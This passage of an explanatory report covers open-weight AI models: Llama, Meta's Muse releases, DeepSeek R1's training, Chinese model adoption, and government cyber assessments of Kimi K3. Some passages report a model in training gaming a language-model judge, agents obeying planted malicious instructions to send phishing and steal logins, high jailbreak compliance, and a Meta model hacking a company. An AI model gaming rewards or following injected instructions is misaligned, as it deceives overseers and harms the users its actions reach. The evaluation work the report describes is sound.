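| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | **92.0** |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | **96.8** | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
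| MATH | Competition maths | 73.8 | 64.5 | **76.6** | 71.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | **59.4** |

Llama 3.1 beat the older GPT-4 on all five tests and was close to the two newer models on most of them, with the clearest gap in graduate-level science. Seven months earlier, Mixtral had only matched GPT-3.5.

The 405B model was hard to run, though. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 810 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold, so Meta also published a compressed version. Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models, which let developers distil the 405B model into smaller ones.

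### Why Meta gave Llama away

Zuckerberg explained the policy in an essay published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The main commercial argument concerned complements, which are products that people use together, so demand for one tends to rise when the other becomes cheaper. Meta sells advertising in its apps, and cheap AI can make those apps more useful and help people produce more content for them. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. He also described Apple's control over what Meta could build on iPhones, and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor for AI in the same way.

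Meta also expected outsiders to improve Llama. Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's published designs for servers and data centres, which suppliers adopted as standards, saving Meta billions of dollars. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* cites Zuckerberg's figure of one billion Llama downloads by March 2025, though one developer may download a model many times. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta later drew on open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google for Muse Spark's training data.

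Recruitment is a less convincing reason. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that openness helped Meta hire, because researchers want to work on systems that many people will adopt. Yet Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of LLaMA's creators, had already left to co-found Mistral, and Meta relied on money to attract researchers when it rebuilt its AI division in 2025. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes Zuckerberg pledging billions of dollars and aggressively poaching researchers.

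A free model also limits what rivals can charge for a similar one. Zuckerberg did not give this as a motive in 2024, but he wrote that developers could run the 405B model for about half the price of GPT-4o. Meta later put pressure on prices without publishing weights. When it launched the closed Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories' "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models from advertising, while companies that depend on API fees and subscriptions cannot.

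On safety, Zuckerberg argued that openness lets more people find a model's faults, and that governments and large institutions with more computing power could check bad actors who had the same models. He also claimed that closing the weights would not keep models from hostile states, which could steal them. The LLaMA leak gives this claim some support, but Meta had given those weights to many outside researchers and asked them not to share them, which is weaker protection than keeping weights on a company's own servers.

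### Llama 4 and the change of policy in 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both are mixtures of experts that use 17 billion parameters per token. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model intended as a teacher model for the others. Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud".

Part of the damage came from Meta's benchmark results. Meta had submitted an unreleased version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, to the voting site Chatbot Arena. That version ranked near the top, but the published one ranked far lower. Fortune reports that Meta later admitted using specialised versions to raise its scores, and that a Meta executive flatly denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Because the weights were public, outsiders could test the released model themselves.

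In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). On a call with investors that day, he denied that this was a real change, since Meta had never opened everything. According to the Bengali news site বং-সময় সংবাদ, the reasons given on the call for caution were that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, that sharing them might mainly help competitors, and that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

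A year earlier, Zuckerberg had argued that publishing a model gave away little, because competitors would soon have something just as good. Size was already a problem with Llama 3.1 405B, which few people could run.

### Which Muse models are open

Meta has published the weights of at least two Muse models, one small and one large.

| Model | Date | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
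| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October 2026 | Open, Meta's own licence |

The Decoder called Muse Spark Meta's first AI model without open weights. Zuckerberg said at the time that the family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first open model was Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark to run on a laptop. According to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026), Meta's likely motives for returning to open models include regaining momentum after disappointing models and winning political support against Chinese competitors. Meta had also signed the July 2026 industry letter defending open weights.

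Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters per token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two linked Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. By then Meta had a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

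### Cost, competition and safety

A company pays to train a model whether or not it publishes the weights. If it publishes them, it gives up revenue it could have earned from a closed model and may also help competitors. In 2024, Meta had almost no such revenue to lose. Its capital spending has risen from $72.2 billion in 2025 to a planned $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026). Meta now sells closed models as a product, through an API and through subscriptions to its Muse agent.

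The licences fit this explanation. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only the largest technology companies. Under the Muse Spark Open licence, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot sets the same threshold for Kimi K3. Meta still lets most developers build on its weights for free, but it now protects itself from cloud companies that would resell the model.

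Fear of helping competitors is a weaker explanation for why Meta didn't release the weights of the first Muse Spark. Wang conceded in June 2026 that the model was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", so OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained little from its weights, though smaller developers and cloud companies would have gained more.

Wang also gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. The model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, and he said such risks are much harder to mitigate once a model is open. This is true because an open release removes the deployment safeguards. Safety concerns may have delayed publication, but Meta released Muse Spark Open six months after the closed launch, saying the model had received additional safety training and met its thresholds for release. Fine-tuning may still undo that training.

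Zuckerberg argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026, that concentrated control of AI was the greater danger. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg wrote that misuse of existing knowledge had been rare, that governments should focus on controlling dangerous materials, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerged. Once weights are published, however, such a change would affect only future releases. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them.

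### Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max

The Chinese company Alibaba has also kept its best model closed. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, only through its paid API. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 71 billion active per token, and that Alibaba has promised to publish smaller models from the series. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

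Alibaba has a clearer commercial reason to withhold weights than Meta had in 2024, because its cloud business sells access to models. Smaller open models can attract developers who may later pay for the closed one. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's security after incidents raised concern about open-weight models and hacking, but does not give this as the reason for withholding the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025.

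## DeepSeek-R1 and the rise of Chinese open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of R1 under the MIT License. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek described its training in detail. By August 2025, Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads.

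### DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a mixture-of-experts model it had released a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 61 layers, and each layer after the third contains one shared expert that processes every token and 256 small experts from which a router picks eight per token.

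Penalising uneven use of the experts can make a model worse, so DeepSeek balanced them mainly by adjusting how they are chosen. Each expert has an extra number that the software adds to its score when picking the eight to run. After every training step, the software lowers this number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts run, and their shares in the result still depend on the original scores.

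V3 also needs far less memory for long texts than an ordinary model of its size. To produce each new token, attention draws on two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads that work with 128 numbers each, so the standard method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses the keys and values into 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, and expands them when attention needs them. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 can handle, takes up:

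$$576 \times 61 \times 128{,}000 \times 2 \approx 9.0\ \text{billion bytes}$$

The standard method would need about 512 billion bytes, enough to fill six 80-gigabyte graphics cards with one user's text.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula used above for Llama 3.1 405B gives a training compute of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model still beat Llama's on most benchmarks, including competition maths, where it scored 61.6% against 49.0%.

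### Training on answers a program can check

Developers often teach a model to solve problems by having it imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek left that stage out when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. It supplied questions and a way to check the final answers, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the loop:

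1. The software takes a question with a known answer, such as a competition maths problem.
2. The model writes 16 answers to it. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
3. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For programming questions, it runs the code against a set of tests. A second reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
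4. The software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The fourth step produces a number called the advantage. With *r<sub>i</sub>* as the reward for answer *i*, it is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format, so they differ only in correctness. The mean is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. On an easier question with 15 correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.26, while the wrong one has −3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the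 model learns nothing from the question.

In the fifth step, the algorithm changes the weights to increase this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Here *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer *i*, divided by the probability before the adjustment. Making a correct answer 1.1 times as likely raises its term from 1.73 to 1.91, and making a wrong one 0.9 times as likely raises its term from −0.58 to −0.52. The clip function removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a limit set by *ε* in one update. *D<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β*, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, controls the penalty for drifting.

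Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes sound steps in wrong answers less likely and mistakes in correct answers more likely. These errors tend to even out over many answers, and R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million (10,400 training steps with 512 answers each).

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and computing by replacing that model with a comparison: it generates a group of answers to the same question and measures each answer's score against the group's average.

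DeepSeek avoided using a language model to judge reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's faults. This happened when DeepSeek used a model to score helpfulness, and the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek's training method therefore works best where a program can check the result. The company left even mathematical proofs out of the training questions, because their correctness was too hard to determine.

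### R1-Zero, R1 and o1

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it began to recheck its work.

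DeepSeek had not taught R1-Zero to do this, but Guo and colleagues note that V3's pre-training data contained a lot of worked reasoning, which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen. Their early attempts with two much smaller models failed. Leaked exam questions may also have raised R1-Zero's scores, since V3's data ran to July 2024 and DeepSeek's filter could miss paraphrases. They are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because V3 started with a low score and the maths questions used for reinforcement learning all dated from before 2023.

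R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning with correct answers, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These steps barely changed the AIME score but raised the score on an instruction-following test from 46.6% to 83.3%.

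| Benchmark | Task | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 39.2 | **79.8** | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 90.2 | **97.3** | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | **65.9** | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | **49.2** | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | **61.7** |
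| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | **75.7** |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | **47.0** |

All the scores are percentages. R1 matched o1 in maths but scored far lower on questions about obscure facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, in the ranking that adjusts for writing style. A January 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

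### What the published costs include

DeepSeek reported the time it used on Nvidia's H800 chips and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts, and post-training | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
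| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The last three stages cost $294,000, a figure DeepSeek disclosed when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to about $6 million for the base model. Developing R1 cost much more than the two figures combined, because the V3 report excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figures exclude preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries or the purchase of chips.

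The reported 2.8 million chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million. At the same assumed rent per chip-hour, Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about ten times DeepSeek's total.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The students learned to predict the examples token by token, with no reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues reported these scores, again as percentages:

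| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o in maths but did much worse in graduate-level science and programming. Distillation evidently transferred a way of working through maths problems more easily than broad knowledge. This matters for misuse because a dangerous task may depend on either.

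Distillation was also far more effective than repeating R1's training on a small model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. The 800,000 distillation examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% as many as V3's pre-training data. Few people could run R1 itself, but the distilled 32B model released with it has much of its mathematical ability. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the smaller model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card.

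### The Chinese models that followed

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested successive models under its own conditions. Its results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* show how quickly the Chinese models improved in 2025, and where they still trailed:

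| Benchmark | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November) | GPT-5 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

CAISI's score for R1 on SWE-bench Verified is about half of the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported. Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the software that lets a model read and edit code, so comparisons are only meaningful between scores from the same tester.

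DeepSeek's V4 series and Z.AI's GLM-5 models followed in 2026. In May, CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

DeepSeek says it published R1's weights to help the open-source community and industry. It probably had commercial reasons too. A foreign company that would never send its data to a server in China can run the weights on its own machines or rent them from an American cloud provider, so DeepSeek can reach customers who would not use a Chinese API. Free models can also lead developers to a paid service, and DeepSeek sells access to its own models. It raised the price of its latest flagships in August 2026. Its usage kept growing, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in the Chinese state-run Global Times.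 But Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese developers struggle to make money from their lead in traffic, and that foreign models remain strong where customers pay for high-value work.

### How widely people use them

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every day inflates the total. A company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download.

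About three-quarters of these downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot. The totals are therefore weak evidence of who uses the most capable open models. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

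Alibaba claims a much higher figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), which also gives Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba evidently counts more models or more platforms than Lambert and Brand do, so its figure is not comparable with theirs.

Derivative models, made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one, are better evidence that developers build on a model. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, about half the number Alibaba claims. These counts leave out derivatives that companies keep private, and they treat a hobbyist's experiment the same as a commercial product.

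OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures use more directly. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens. The six Chinese models in its top nine accounted for 111 trillion, or 53%, and the three American ones for 19 trillion, or 9%. The rest went to models outside the top nine, so these are not complete national shares. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens.

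OpenRouter's data exclude traffic on developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, as Yicai Global notes. ChatGPT users, for example, aren't counted. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, which probably favours cheap ones. The share also depends on which models are included in the total. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for January 2026 is a share of the leading open models only, whereas The Decoder, citing CNBC, gives Chinese models between 30% and 46% of all OpenRouter traffic in the months after 8 February.

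The evidence that US companies build on Chinese models consists mostly of individual cases. Meta used Alibaba's models for Muse Spark. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said this saved millions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies had begun moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared.

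### Security and censorship

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, including the open gpt-oss. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording requests to get past refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

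CAISI carried out the study under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as evidence that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read the headline conclusions with care, but the measured gaps are large. The hijacking result matters most to ordinary businesses, whose agents read emails and web pages from strangers. Jailbreaking matters less for a downloaded model, since a determined user can remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

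Users who download R1 don't get the safety filter that DeepSeek runs on its website, which flags requests that match a list of keywords and has V3 review those conversations. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of 1,120 questions with the filter, similar to o1's 9.0%, and to 25.2% without it. Guo and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers R1 as a service add similar checks, but the MIT License doesn't require it.

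CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing it only in English would miss most of the problem. A company that uses the weights unchanged gets a model with the same bias, though fine-tuning may reduce it.

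### What outside researchers could learn

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models before publication in *Nature*, which AI companies rarely do. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and V3's base model, so researchers can compare the same network before and after reinforcement learning and test the models without the filters on DeepSeek's website.

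Guo and colleagues write that V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the weights don't show what DeepSeek trained on. That left room for later American accusations that Chinese developers had distilled closed models without permission.

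## Kimi K3 and the lag between open and closed models

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and came close to the best American models on many programming tests. But British and American government testers found it well behind those models at hacking.

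The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. It matters for misuse because it is roughly how long a dangerous capability stays behind a developer's safeguards. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. They differ mainly because testers choose different tasks and count the months differently.

### Kimi K3 at its release

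Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). That is 1.8% of them, compared with a quarter for Mixtral. It accepts images and can work with up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot trained the model with compressed weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so that it would learn to use less precise numbers. Even so, the company recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

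Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed the two strongest closed models on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat the others it had tested. These are some of the company's results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | **73.0** | 59.0 | 46.2 |
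| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | **88.8** | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| SWE Marathon | Long programming jobs | **42.0** | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | **94.1** | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.5 | **53.3** | 44.5 | 49.8 | not given |

Moonshot didn't run every model with the same agent software, and in some tests the weaker Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5 refused. These choices could favour Kimi K3. They made little difference on DeepSWE, at least, where the official leaderboard lists Kimi K3 at 67.3% with different software.

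The ranking site Arena placed Kimi K3 above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 placed ahead of Opus 4.8 while costing 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited these results as a sign that the American lead was gone. The release soon set off a debate in Washington over restricting open weights, although a model's skill at building web pages is weak evidence of how well it can break into computers.

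### The joint British and American assessment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service. They published their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches. These range from triggering the flawed code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

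Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the milestone that matters most to an attacker, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. A difference of a few points on this benchmark means little, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. In those earlier tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

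The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

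One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, someone who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>). A failed attempt in a simulation uses only computing time, but on a real network it could also alert the defenders.

The assessors concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They also gave several limits:

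- The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also put in a path for the attacker to find.
- The results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.
- The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models.
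- The assessors switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

The last of these makes the gap look larger than it would be for many attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt every attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol's or Fable 5's might have blocked some. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to someone who cannot get past a closed model's filters.

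### How to calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tests, find the latest leading closed model that the open one matches, and count the time between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses this method, and its results for GLM-5.2 show how much the estimated lag depends on the test.

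Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, which cover skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in web software, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, on 5 February. In the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, 6.7 months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore reported a lag of four to seven months. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models across software, science, mathematics and hacking, and found it level with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, which gives a lag of 6.1 months.

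Measuring the lag between release dates gives its length on the day the open model comes out. The lag then grows until someone releases a better open model. If GLM-5.2 was still the best open model at hacking on 26 July, the day before Kimi K3's weights came out, the lag on the short tasks had grown from 131 days to 171, or 5.6 months.

Epoch AI includes this waiting time by averaging over days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its general capability index. It then found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days since. The average was four months.

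"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were on average 8 points behind, and Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

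CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On its scale, a model with score *s* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d - s)/400}}$$

CAISI's scores follow the Elo formula used by Chatbot Arena, with a task in place of the opponent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, scored 800, which means it would solve a task of difficulty 800 half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999, would solve the same task 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, would solve it 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results were closest to those of GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

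### The measurements side by side

Three further estimates use other methods. The safety research firm Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the models complete half the time, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, applied the same idea to general tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI built a hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the index to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed ones.

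| Tester and date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
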